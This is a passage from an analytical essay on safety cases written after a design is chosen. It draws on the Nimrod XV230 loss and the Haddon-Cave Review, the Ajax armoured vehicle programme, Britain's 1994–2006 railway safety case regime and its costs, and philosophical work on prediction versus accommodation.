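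Investigators had to infer much of this because enemy forces cut short their examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought a leaking coupling was as likely a source of the fuel as an overflow, while Haddon-Cave, who had newer evidence, thought an overflow more likely. If he was right, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and a mechanic looking for broken parts would have found nothing wrong. Finding the danger required a hazard analysis of how the refuelling system, the air conditioning and the duct affected one another.

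### Three organisations and one assumption

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. The MOD's Nimrod project team managed the work and completed the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work began in April 2001 and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

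Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He found that people in all three organisations assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew, so each organisation had little reason to look closely at the others' work.

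BAE Systems planned its phases of the safety case poorly and rushed them. It left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified", with no risk category. The two groups overlapped, so work was unfinished on between 40% and 70% of the hazards. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

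The project team had left a relatively junior person to manage the safety case without adequate supervision. The team signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports carefully or involving enough of the people who operated the aircraft. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, then signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Part of the trouble was that nobody had settled QinetiQ's role. The project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser, and QinetiQ never asked the team to clarify what it wanted.

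A reviewer who looked quickly at the hazard log would have found the gap. If 40% of the entries in a long log are open, a reviewer who picks five at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one open entry, and one who picks ten has a chance of over 99%. Even a reviewer who knew nothing about aircraft could have asked why the work was incomplete.

Thirty years of flying was some evidence that the Nimrod was safe, but weak evidence about a rare fire. Suppose the fleet had flown 400,000 hours (an invented figure) without one. A statistician could then be 95% confident only that such fires happened less than once in about 133,000 hours, which a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would reach in 13 years. Even this overstates the evidence, because the aircraft changed during those hours. If only half of them came after the refuelling change, the figure would fall to one fire in 67,000 hours, or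 less than seven years of flying.

The Nimrod's safety record was also worse than the assumption implied. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* mentions three other Nimrods that the RAF had lost, including one whose crew had to ditch with a fire they could not put out.

### Hazard H73

BAE Systems had identified the danger from the cross-feed duct, at least in outline, as H73 in the hazard log, but left it open and unclassified. In the third phase, the MOD's project team had to assign risk categories to the unfinished hazards, and it marked H73 "tolerable".

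The safety case contained several mistakes about the bay and the duct, which the Military Aviation Authority sets out in its manual:

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft itself |
|---|---|
| The bay has a system to detect and suppress fire | The bay had neither |
| Crews use the duct only to start engines | The duct was routinely in use throughout a flight |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and had deteriorated |
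| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

At the stated rate, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours to produce 30 leaks in a year, which would take more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. The discrepancy would be smaller if the rate was meant to apply to each coupling separately, though the Military Aviation Authority still judged the rate far too optimistic. Maintenance crews could have corrected the figure from experience. But according to the chapter of the Review reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, a veterans' association, nobody was tracking the trend in leaks or had analysed the history of duct failures.

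The errors also supported each other. A low risk category looks reasonable if leaks are very rare, the duct is usually cold and the bay can put out its own fire. Correcting only one error might not have changed the category. Someone who visited the aircraft with a mechanic and a crew member could have corrected all four.

The officer who had led the project team told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable", Army Technology reported. He said that the team should have graded it higher, which would have led to further action. He mainly blamed the original design, which put fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave agreed that the design was flawed, but he also criticised the people who had the chance to notice the flaws.

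In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, the air-conditioning system's hot-air duct ruptured on a different Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but XV230 flew for another 22 months.

### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave used the term "paper safety" for the habit of relying on documents for reassurance while leaving the dangers they describe unexamined. Eight years after his Review, he was still warning about it in a speech to the nuclear industry's trade association (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Review listed 12 shortcomings that he considered common in safety cases, three of which are particularly relevant to arguments written after the design was chosen.

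Haddon-Cave used the word "archaeology" for safety cases on old equipment, which often do little more than dig up design and compliance documents from decades earlier. Those documents record what the designers intended and may not reflect later changes to the aircraft. The Nimrod safety case, for example, stated that crews used the cross-feed duct only to start engines, which would have been nearer the truth before British Aerospace added the air conditioning.

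People write "compliance only" safety cases because a regulation demands them. These tend to follow the same mechanical format and give the answer the customer or designer wants. Haddon-Cave reported that secretaries at outside consultancies had prepared some of them. One BAE Systems employee working on the Nimrod safety case in 2004 called this kind of paperwork "bumpf".

A safety case becomes a "self-fulfilling prophecy" when its writers set out to argue that the equipment is safe instead of asking what could make it dangerous. This can happen even if they have up-to-date information and take the work seriously. An engineer looking for reasons to close a hazard will welcome a statement that the bay has a fire suppression system, whereas one trying to work out how the aircraft might burn will want to inspect the extinguisher.

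The other shortcomings include excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, and giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Haddon-Cave also complained of safety cases that nobody used after they were finished. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to the Nimrod safety case, and the people who operated the aircraft from RAF Kinloss did not know it existed.

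Haddon-Cave described these faults with words such as "often" and "routinely", which do not show how many safety cases have them. Other industries report similar experience. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide to safety cases lists common problems its inspectors have found. One is an ALARP justification "tagged on" at the end, after the decisions have been made. Another is a "good news culture", in which expert judgement nearly always supports the claim that no further work is necessary. Inspectors have also found probabilistic analyses that looked impressive but rested on poor data and were used to justify doing nothing.

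### Risk Cases

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to replace safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases" written by its own staff. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, by the consultancy Risktec, lists his six principles, whose initials spell SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

These principles would have helped with much of what went wrong. If the crews at Kinloss had been given a short document they could read, one of them might have pointed out that the duct was hot for most of the flight. Unfinished hazard assessments are also harder to overlook in 20 pages than in several volumes.

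Bringing the work in-house is a less certain remedy. BAE Systems left H73 unfinished, but the MOD's own project team wrongly marked it tolerable. Staff who work with an aircraft every day know more about it than a consultant does, but they may also be surer that it is safe. Haddon-Cave's wider recommendations partly address this with a principle of independence and an independent authority to regulate military airworthiness.

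None of the six principles concerns timing. A project team could write a succinct, home-grown and readable Risk Case a month after the design freeze, and it would have no more influence on the design than a long one written at the same time.

The Military Aviation Authority did not adopt the name, and its manual still refers to safety cases. The manual also acknowledges that the old problems continued, and that safety cases were all too often simply a store of evidence without a coherent argument connecting it to the claim of safety. The regulator found in its audits that people poorly understood how to develop a robust case, especially while the MOD was acquiring new aircraft. The military then had to restrict how it used the aircraft in service to manage the resulting safety problems.

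The regulator commissioned researchers, who reported in October 2016, seven years after the Review. They recommended rules to ensure that safety requirements influence what the MOD buys, and a system in which the regulator endorses the safety case at important programme milestones. The regulator accepted the recommendations and incorporated them where it thought appropriate. The recommendations address timing much more directly than the SHAPED principles do, because a regulator that has to endorse a case at an early milestone can object before the design is complete.

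### Criticism of the Review

The Review was not a statutory public inquiry. Haddon-Cave worked in MOD premises, with some staff on loan from the ministry. Pennington nevertheless had no doubt that the Review was independent, given its conclusions and Haddon-Cave's willingness to name the people at fault. Haddon-Cave singled out ten people for significant criticism, five of them from the MOD.

Other critics think Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. He traced the organisational causes mainly to the period from 1998, when the MOD began a series of cuts and reorganisations, including a drive to reduce support costs by 20%. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, on a campaigning website, argues that the failures began earlier and that he ignored evidence of this. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, on the same site, claims that the MOD made three successive cuts of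 28% to its direct airworthiness budget from 1991. Three such cuts would have left about 37% of the original budget. It also objects that Haddon-Cave praised the RAF's chief engineer of that period while criticising a later officer for smaller savings.

The site is partisan, so its figures need checking against the documents it cites, such as a 1992 report on the airworthiness of Chinook helicopters. If the critics are right, the MOD could not have solved the problem just by returning to its pre-1998 arrangements. Whether or not they are right about who was responsible for the budget, the safety case contained errors.

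Haddon-Cave also disagreed with the coroner, who had recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until the MOD completed certain repairs. He thought this recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP, and he rejected the coroner's remark that the MOD had a "cavalier approach to safety". In his view, the problems were structural, cultural and procedural.

His strongest claim, that a good safety case would have prevented the accident, is plausible but cannot be tested. The log already included the hazard, and the aircraft and its crews could have supplied the correct information. But someone would still have had to act on a higher risk category, at a time when the MOD was under pressure to save money.

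### An old aircraft and a new design

The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case in 2001 had not chosen where to put the duct in 1969, whereas the analyst who wrote the late ALARP justification at the invented chemical plant had to defend the company's recent choice of layout. As Haddon-Cave describes it, the Nimrod project team had already decided that the risk from hazard H73 was tolerable, so it never considered whether the cost of a fix would be grossly disproportionate.

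The Nimrod safety case is good evidence that a safety case can fail when the people writing it are sure of the conclusion, even if they have no recent decision to protect. It is much weaker evidence of how the cost of rework distorts an analysis, and it does not show that a late safety case is bound to be useless. After the accident the MOD took many steps to deal with safety problems in the fleet, and the Nimrods continued to fly. Some of that work could presumably have been done in 2004.

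Cost might have become an obstacle if the analysis had gone further, because the RAF expected to replace its Nimrods but kept postponing their retirement. Haddon-Cave thought that XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006 if its successor had not been late. Suppose a fix would have prevented 0.02 expected deaths a year. An analyst who assumed that the aircraft had three years left would have credited the fix with preventing 0.06 deaths. If the aircraft then flew for nine years, the correct figure would be 0.18, three times the analyst's estimate. There is no sign that anyone made this calculation for the duct, but an operator of any ageing aircraft could make this mistake.

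Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, coined a term that fits new designs more closely, the "apologetic safety case". Haddon-Cave endorsed Kelly's 2008 article and recommended it to people who write safety cases. In the Military Aviation Authority's summary of the argument, a thorough safety case written after the design is final may reveal that the equipment is unsafe. The developer can then restrict its use, redesign it (which may be economically or politically unacceptable), or assemble whatever evidence is available into an excuse, along the lines of "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...".

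### Ajax

The British Army's Ajax programme is a better test of what happens with new equipment. Ajax is a family of armoured vehicles whose main purpose is reconnaissance, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021). It tests the reforms that followed the Nimrod accident only indirectly, because the Military Aviation Authority regulates aircraft, not vehicles. But the MOD was the customer in both cases, and its 2002 rules on safety cases were not confined to aircraft.

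The MOD chose to manufacture the Ajax vehicles while it was still demonstrating that the design worked. Overt Defense's *"Complex Combination" Of Institutional Weaknesses Allowed Ajax-Related Hearing Injuries* (2021) reports that this covered six kinds of vehicle at four build standards. The ministry's reviewers found that teams were not used to working this way, and that it caused confusion, disagreement and sometimes paralysis. It also exposed more people to harm, because the Army was running reliability trials on vehicles built to the earliest standard.

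Building vehicles before the trials are complete has much the same effect as an early design freeze, because each vehicle built makes a later change more expensive. Suppose, using invented prices, that a modification to reduce vibration costs £200,000 per vehicle on the production line and £500,000 as a retrofit. The MOD had received 26 vehicles by March 2022 (National Audit Office, 2022), and retrofitting them would cost £7.8 million more than building them with the modification. The extra cost would increase with each delivery, and so would the temptation to argue that the vehicles were acceptable as they were.

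In December 2018 the Army issued a safety notice that restricted how soldiers could use Ajax because of vibration and identified the need for a longer-term design upgrade. A minister disclosed this to Parliament in a statement published in Parallel Parliament's *Ajax Armoured Vehicle Procurement* (2021). Trials at the Army's armoured trials and development unit nevertheless began in November 2019. In Kelly's terms, the Army had chosen to restrict the vehicle's use and put off the redesign.

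David King, the MOD's director of health, safety and environmental protection, investigated independently of the team delivering Ajax. He found that the Army had failed to act on a series of warnings about noise and vibration (Ripley, 2021). By 9 December 2021 the MOD had identified 310 people exposed to the noise and vibration. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health, but 17 were still under specialist outpatient care. When the minister published King's report, he told Parliament that it had found "serious failings in the processes followed" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2021).

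These findings concern warnings that the Army failed to act on. They do not establish that anybody wrote an ALARP argument to defend a finished design. In both programmes the hazard was on record, as H73 for the Nimrod and in a safety notice for the Ajax. An earlier or better safety document might not have protected the soldiers on the Ajax if nobody had the authority or inclination to stop the trials.

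The MOD responded differently this time. It published an internal investigation while the vehicles were still in trials, whereas the Nimrod Review came three years after 14 people had died. It also did not declare the vehicles ready for service when they missed their target dates of July 2020 and June 2021, which a ministry determined to justify the design might have done.

The minister gave a reason for caution about reform by report when he told Parliament that there had been about 13 formal reports on defence procurement in the previous 35 years, and that the foundations of success were already well known. In March 2022 he said that the MOD was implementing King's 20 recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament (2022). That month the National Audit Office reported that Ajax's noise and vibration problems were unresolved and that the MOD had not set a new date for bringing the vehicle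 into service.

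## Rail: the British safety case regime from 1994 to 2006

Safety cases became compulsory on Britain's railways in 1994, as the government broke up the state operator, British Rail, for privatisation. Certificates replaced them in 2006. The complaint that railway safety cases were costly paperwork needs different evidence from the complaint that companies wrote them after deciding what to do, because the cost of a safety case does not indicate when it was written. There are official figures for the cost, but much less evidence about the timing.

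### Who accepted whose case

After privatisation, a train operator ran its trains on rails and signals that belonged to another company, Railtrack. Both companies needed a safety case. According to Johnson's *Safety Cases*, each safety case contained a safety policy, a risk assessment, a description of how the company managed safety, and the measures that controlled the risks.

HSE accepted the safety case of Railtrack, which controlled the track. Railtrack accepted the train operators' cases, and the railway inspectorate checked that it had considered them properly. Railtrack had to be satisfied that each operator's procedures would allow it to meet its own safety duties. The operators were also Railtrack's customers, which gave it a reason to be lenient, although it had an interest in keeping badly run trains off its track.

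The *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* replaced the original rules on 31 December 2000. Under the new rules, the infrastructure company made a recommendation on train operators' cases and HSE took the final decision. HSE had to give reasons if it disagreed with the recommendation.

*The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, known as ROGS, ended the regime. After 30 September 2006, nobody could run trains on the main line without a safety management system and a current safety certificate. Companies in charge of track needed an equivalent safety authorisation.

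| | Safety case | Certificate or authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Describe a safety management system and follow it | Establish and maintain a safety management system |
| How long acceptance lasts | No fixed end, but a review after three years | Five years at most |
| Important changes | HSE must agree beforehand | The company notifies the regulator |
| Withdrawal | No provision for it | The regulator can revoke it |
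| Outside audit | Every year | No such requirement |

The regime ended mainly because a 2004 European directive required a common system of certificates. HSE called the old and new schemes "broadly comparable in intention and effect" in its impact assessment, which is included in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006). The end of the regime is therefore weak evidence that safety cases had failed.

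### What the paperwork cost

The impact assessment gives these costs at 2003 prices:

| Company | Preparing a case and getting it accepted | Each three-year review |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger or freight train operator | £70,000 to £120,000 | £11,000 to £35,000 |
| Large track contractor | £40,000 to £100,000 | £9,000 to £40,000 |
| Network Rail, Railtrack's successor | £1.05 million | £103,000 |
| Heritage railway | about £20,000 | £1,000 to £6,000 |

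A train operator also paid for revisions between reviews. HSE's assumptions imply that each one cost between £1,500 and £15,000.

Most of the figures for the larger companies come from HSE's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations*, which the consultancy BOMEL carried out in 2004. It put the cost of Network Rail's safety case at £5.1 million, but HSE thought this very high and used its own estimate of £1.05 million instead. HSE also left out some extreme values for other companies, so the true costs probably varied more than the table shows.

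HSE expected that ending the three-year reviews would save mainline companies between £220,000 and £640,000 a year. It put the cost of deaths and injuries on the main line at about £127 million a year, so the reviews would have justified their cost by preventing between 0.2% and 0.5% of that harm. HSE did not estimate how much harm the reviews prevented.

After allowing for the cost of certificates, HSE calculated that the change would save between £54,000 and £785,000 a year on the main line. Even if all of this had gone to the 52 mainline companies that still needed a certificate, each would have saved an average of only about £1,000 to £15,000 a year. HSE assumed that a new certificate would cost 70% as much as a new safety case. If the two had cost the same, the low estimate would have been close to zero.

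There also seems to be a mistake in the calculation. HSE counted a saving of £420,000 a year because charter train operators would no longer need exemptions from the safety case rules. But it said there were about 70 exemptions a year at £3,500 each, which is only £245,000. With that correction, the mainline result ranges from a saving of about £610,000 a year to an extra cost of about £120,000. The £3,500 may instead be a misprint, since 70 exemptions at £6,000 each would cost £420,000. However, HSE also left out a real saving on annual audits because it could not put a figure on them.

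In *Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 (as amended)* (2016), the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, repeated HSE's original estimate that ROGS would cost business between £5 million and £9.4 million a year. Nearly all of that came from new rules on safety-critical work, which extended training and competence checks to more workers. Some of those rules implemented recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. The package that abolished safety cases was therefore expected to cost the industry far more than it saved in paperwork.

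These estimates rest on little data, as only seven companies had answered HSE's questionnaire in full and another 21 in part. By these estimates, a safety case was a noticeable expense for an individual train operator but a small one for the industry, which supports a modest version of the complaint about cost.

The regime also took up inspectors' time. HSE wanted its inspectors to spend less time assessing documents and more time checking how companies controlled risks on the ground. It expected this change to improve safety but could not say by how much. Companies' spending on safety cases does not account for any hazards, such as a dangerous junction, that inspectors would have found if they had not been reading documents.

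### When companies wrote their arguments

Most of the network already existed in 1994, so companies wrote the first safety cases long after engineers had chosen the signals and trains. The safety cases were therefore retrospective, like those for old North Sea platforms, but that did not make them post hoc justifications. The companies had inherited most of the designs from British Rail, so they had less reason to defend them than if they had chosen the designs themselves.

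A company that later wanted to make a material revision to its safety case had to get HSE's agreement first. But it could comply and still write the argument for a change after deciding to make it. For example, a train operator's board might approve new working practices in January, commission the revised safety case in May and introduce the practices in September with HSE's agreement. HSE would have seen the argument before any passenger faced the new risk, but work on it would have started four months after the board's decision.

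ROGS removed even this check by requiring companies only to notify the regulator of such changes. But the regulator gained the power to revoke a certificate, so a company that managed safety badly faced more serious consequences.

A railway safety case mainly covered how a company operated. New designs came under separate regulations, which from 1994 required HSE to approve new works, plant and equipment item by item. HSE later estimated compliance with these regulations at about 80%, but the estimate does not distinguish companies that skipped approval from those that asked for it too late.

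ROGS replaced this approval with "safety verification" by a competent person, who could be the company's own employee. It required verification only for projects that brought a significant new risk. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, argued that whoever introduces new equipment is best placed to control its risks. Tram and light rail operators objected to relying on checks by the builders of their systems. According to the Department for Transport, they expected the builders to be under commercial pressure to hand over a system before resolving all its safety risks. The operators later accepted the principle for work under their own control.

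That objection describes how a late argument could arise, because a builder that has finished a tramway wants a verifier to approve it. But the operators were predicting what might happen under the new scheme, and had no record of it happening under the old one. There is little direct evidence that railway companies generally wrote their safety cases after making the decisions, and much less than there is for the cost. A researcher could look for it by sampling material revisions and comparing the date of each analysis with the date the board approved the change or signed the contract.

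Network Rail's recent practice suggests that the answer might differ between kinds of hazard. ORR and Network Rail commissioned the engineering consultancy Arup to examine how Network Rail weighs the costs and benefits of safety measures. Arup's *Independent Reporter* (2025) covers five case studies. For level crossings, Arup found a mature process in which staff estimate the risk at each crossing, consider local conditions and re-examine decisions after an incident or a rise in costs.

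Arup did not find a structured assessment of costs and benefits for Network Rail's decisions on track worker safety, and the people involved disagreed about what had driven those decisions. Anyone at Network Rail writing an ALARP argument for them now would have to guess at the reasons or choose among conflicting accounts. Arup had limited information about this case and was judging the company's processes, not how safe the railway was. Its findings also come from long after 2006, so they cannot show what companies did under the safety case regime, though they do show that abolishing safety cases did not guarantee better reasoning.

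Even the good process for level crossings had an odd formula. If C is the cost of a measure, S the money it saves and B the value of its safety benefit, Network Rail calculated

C / (B + S)

while guidance from the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, uses

(C − S) / B

Suppose a new barrier costs £1 million, saves £400,000 in maintenance and prevents harm worth £100,000. Network Rail's formula adds the saving to the safety benefit, which gives a ratio of cost to benefit of 2. The industry's formula subtracts the saving from the cost, which gives 6. With a disproportion factor of three, Network Rail would have to install the barrier under its own formula but could refuse it under the industry's. Whenever the factor is above one and the measure saves money, Network Rail's formula is more favourable to installing it. An unusual method therefore does not always mean that somebody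 wanted to avoid spending money. Network Rail has since developed a tool closer to the industry guidance.

### Automatic train protection

Automatic train protection (ATP) intervenes when a driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal. It is a useful test of the regime because it required a large investment in the design of the railway, while most safety cases described how companies would operate the equipment and infrastructure they already had.

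In the late 1990s, the Health and Safety Commission proposed requiring a cheaper alternative, the train protection and warning system (TPWS). The trade magazine Railway Gazette reported that TPWS would stop trains at red signals and catch those approaching certain places too fast. Companies would have to install it by 1 January 2004 at signals protecting potentially conflicting routes, at major speed restrictions and at station buffer stops. They would also have to equip every cab. HSE estimated the cost at £100 million.

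The Commission had a cost estimate when it proposed the rule, but engineers were still developing TPWS. It therefore set the requirement before the design was finished, unlike a company that finishes a design and then looks for an argument to justify it. This sequence applies only to TPWS and does not show whether the case against full ATP was made before or after anyone had ruled it out. Settling that would require the date of the first complete cost-benefit analysis and evidence of what ministers and railway managers had already decided by then.

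The Commission believed that only new regulations could ensure progress within a reasonable time, even though railway companies had been writing safety cases since 1994. One explanation is that no company could justify the investment alone, because the trackside equipment and the cab equipment each work only with the other. If Railtrack and a train operator each assessed only their own half, both could truthfully report that it would prevent no deaths unless the other company acted. The regulations solved this problem by setting a common deadline for both.

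The price of £100 million was also low enough that the gross disproportion test could require TPWS. In a later impact assessment, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.34 million. Ignoring inflation and running costs, TPWS would have to prevent about 75 deaths over its life to pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a disproportion factor of three, the number falls to about 25, which is fewer than died at Ladbroke Grove.

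TPWS also changed the case for full ATP. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people would die in preventable collisions over the life of the equipment. TPWS would cost £100 million and save 60 of them, while ATP would cost £600 million and save 90.

| Comparison (illustrative) | Extra cost | Extra deaths prevented | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPWS instead of no protection | £100 million | 60 | 1.2 |
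| ATP instead of no protection | £600 million | 90 | 5 |
| ATP instead of TPWS | £500 million | 30 | 12 |
| ATP after installing TPWS | £600 million | 30 | 15 |

With a disproportion factor of six, ATP is reasonably practicable when compared with an unprotected railway but not when compared with TPWS, even before TPWS has been installed. A reviewer of the real decision would therefore need to know when TPWS became the baseline, as well as ATP's cost per life saved.

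Choosing the cheaper system could still be a good decision. TPWS would cost far less for each death prevented, and a railway that could install it several years earlier than ATP might save people who would otherwise die before ATP was installed.

### The accident record

The regime's defenders can point out that privatisation had divided the railway among dozens of companies, and somebody had to coordinate them. The regime required the companies to write down in their safety cases how their procedures fitted together. Network Rail evidently valued this, because it was particularly worried that ROGS would no longer require train operators to comply with Network Rail's safety case. The government replied that the European directive required companies to cooperate as equals.

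They can also point to a good safety record. In its impact assessment, HSE reported a general improvement in rail safety that had continued after privatisation in 1994. Between 1992 and 2001, trains averaged 0.4 passenger deaths per billion kilometres travelled. The figure for cars in 2001 was 2.9, about seven times as high, though buses and coaches had a slightly lower rate than trains, at 0.3.

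This record is consistent with the safety cases having worked well or having made no difference. If deaths had already been falling by 5% a year, that trend alone would have reduced them by 40% over the next decade. Privatisation, new trains and changes in signalling also affected safety in those years, so comparing accidents before and after 1994 cannot isolate the effect of the safety cases.

The number of deaths also varies too much from year to year for a comparison over a short period to be reliable. HSE counted 32 deaths across all of Britain's railways in 2001/02 and 50 in 2002/03, with the safety case regime in place throughout. One serious accident can account for much of such a change.

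A better study would compare companies that used their safety cases differently, and would count frequent warning signs, such as trains passing red signals, as well as deaths. But even proof that the regime saved lives would not show whether companies wrote their safety cases before or after choosing a design, because a safety case written after a company had bought its trains could still improve how drivers used them.

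## When an argument written afterwards is still a good argument

A train operator that writes its safety case after buying its trains may still be right that the trains are safe, and if so, it is hard to see why the timing should count against the safety case. Philosophers and lawyers have both dealt with versions of this problem, and the answer depends largely on what a reader can check without trusting the writer.

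### The case for ignoring the date

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from the reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) mentions the orthodox view that how a scientist discovered a theory does not affect how well the evidence supports it.

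Parts of a safety case can be checked without knowing when or why they were written. Suppose an engineer calculates that a relief valve can release 12 kg of gas a second and that the worst fire would produce 9 kg a second. Anyone with the drawings can check both figures, whether the engineer calculated them before or after the company ordered the valve, and even if the engineer was hoping for that answer.

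*A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) recommends that software engineers "fake" a rational design process for every project by producing the documents they would have written if they had followed one. Nobody ever does follow one, because customers do not know exactly what they want, engineers learn things during the work that invalidate earlier decisions, and some engineers start with a favourite idea they want to try out. Mathematicians do much the same. Their first proof is often tortuous, and the one they publish is usually very different, because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how somebody found it.

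This defence of tidying up does not cover every late document. Parnas and Clements wanted engineers to design through the documents, so that no decision counted until someone had written it into them. They had little respect for documentation that programmers write as an afterthought because a bureaucrat requires it. They observed that by the end of a project, the writers know the system so well that the major decisions seem obvious to them, and they record small details instead. An ALARP demonstration most needs to give reasons for those major decisions.

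A reader can also check a proof more fully than an ALARP demonstration, because every step of a proof is on the page. The central claim of an ALARP demonstration is that no further reasonably practicable measure remains. A reader cannot confirm this from a list of rejected measures, because any measure the company overlooked would be missing from the list. The reader has to rely on the company having searched properly, and when it searched and what it wanted to find are evidence of whether it did.

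### Late proof in safety law

British criminal law is fairly tolerant of late arguments. Pump Court's *Engineering Risk Assessments and the Law* (2025), a barrister's guide for other lawyers, explains that the offence under the 1974 Act is exposing people to a risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that once the prosecution has proved exposure to a material risk, the dutyholder has to show that it took all reasonably practicable steps. The dutyholder makes that case in court, often years after choosing the design. HSE's principles for its inspectors set no deadline for writing the argument, and they leave the final judgement to the courts.

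A company could therefore have a defence only if its plant was safe, however good or poor its paperwork. A company with a safe plant but poor paperwork might still have broken the law, because dutyholders have a separate statutory duty to assess their risks. An analysis commissioned for the trial may show that the plant was safe, but not that the company assessed the risks in time.

A justification written afterwards may also persuade a court less than the legal principle suggests. According to Pump Court, courts consider not just the document but also what the company did about training, maintenance and supervision. The guide advises lawyers to check that the company produced its assessment at the time of the work, "not after the event to justify a position". One barrister's advice does not bind a court, but it probably shows how the other side will attack a late document.

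Anyone who writes the argument late also has to work out what people could have known earlier. In *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011), the Court of Appeal said that the risk must have been real and foreseeable, but that nobody need have predicted the precise accident. Ball-King (2020), in *Risk-based Regulation in the UK*, describes courts judging what was reasonable from both before and after the event, and warns that psychological factors may affect how they assess the earlier risk for sentencing. People who know that a tank exploded tend to think the explosion was more likely than it seemed beforehand. A company that writes its argument after 20 years without an accident may think the risk was lower than it seemed at the start.

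### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries about whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicted than from facts its author built it to fit. They call the second case accommodation. An ALARP demonstration written after the design has been chosen resembles accommodation, because the writer knows the conclusion and builds an argument that reaches it.

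The philosopher Patrick Maher illustrated the difference with an example. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and says that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down predictions for 100 tosses before the first one, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss, because the first has only repeated results they had already seen. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or less than one in a billion billion billion, so the second person almost certainly has some method of predicting the coin.

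If an engineer uses a model to forecast a new plant's leak rate and the forecast turns out to be right, people have a reason to trust the model's other forecasts, such as the frequency of a large fire. They have much less reason to trust them if the engineer adjusted the model until it reproduced the leaks already on record.

Philosophers explain the advantage in several ways, three of which bear on safety arguments:

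- Peter Lipton's explanation is fudging. Someone who has to reach a known result may bend the theory to get there, and may be a poor judge of how far it has bent. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, supporters of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.
- Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If the archer hits a target that was already there, this is evidence of good aim. If a theorist designed the theory to fit the facts, the fit is no evidence that the theorist's methods aim reliably at the truth.
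- Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the problem in theories that follow the random errors in the data as well as the real pattern. Such a theory fits the old data very closely and predicts new data badly.

Hitchcock and Sober do not think that accommodation is always inferior. Statisticians can estimate how well a model will predict new data with a score devised by Hirotugu Akaike:

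log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of quantities the modeller was free to adjust. If a reader can calculate this score for two theories, it no longer matters which of them predicted the data. The history is useful only to a reader who cannot see how the theorist built the theory. ALARP calculations have no such score, but a similar caution applies. An analyst who could adjust the failure rate, the effectiveness of fire-fighting, the speed of evacuation and the disproportion factor would have had little trouble getting the design to pass.

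John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was imaginary. He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, supports the theory. A lucky guess is no better supported because it was made before the data were seen. Similarly, a company that fills in an ALARP template at concept selection without thinking about it deserves no credit for doing so early.

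Evidence can also support a claim that was built to fit it. Deborah Mayo gives the example of someone who calculates a class's average exam score from all the scores and reports it. The claim fits the data by design, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. Similarly, if an inspector measures a finished blast wall and reports that it is 300 mm thick, the report deserves belief even though it was written after the wall was built. Mayo's standard is that a claim should pass a severe test, which is one it would probably have failed if it were false.

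The comparison with science is too favourable to post hoc justifications in one respect. A scientist who fits a theory to existing observations is working from something that is usually true, whereas the writer of a post hoc justification is working from the conclusion that the design is acceptable, which may be false.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that when scientists build a theory to fit existing data, the data are less likely to be fraudulent, because nobody needed to falsify them to make the theory look good. The same applies to old maintenance logs. Mechanics who recorded fuel leaks years before anyone planned a safety case had no reason to make the leaks look rare, so a late safety case that relies on their records has good evidence. Data the company collects after it knows what it wants to prove do not have this advantage.

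### What a favourable result is worth

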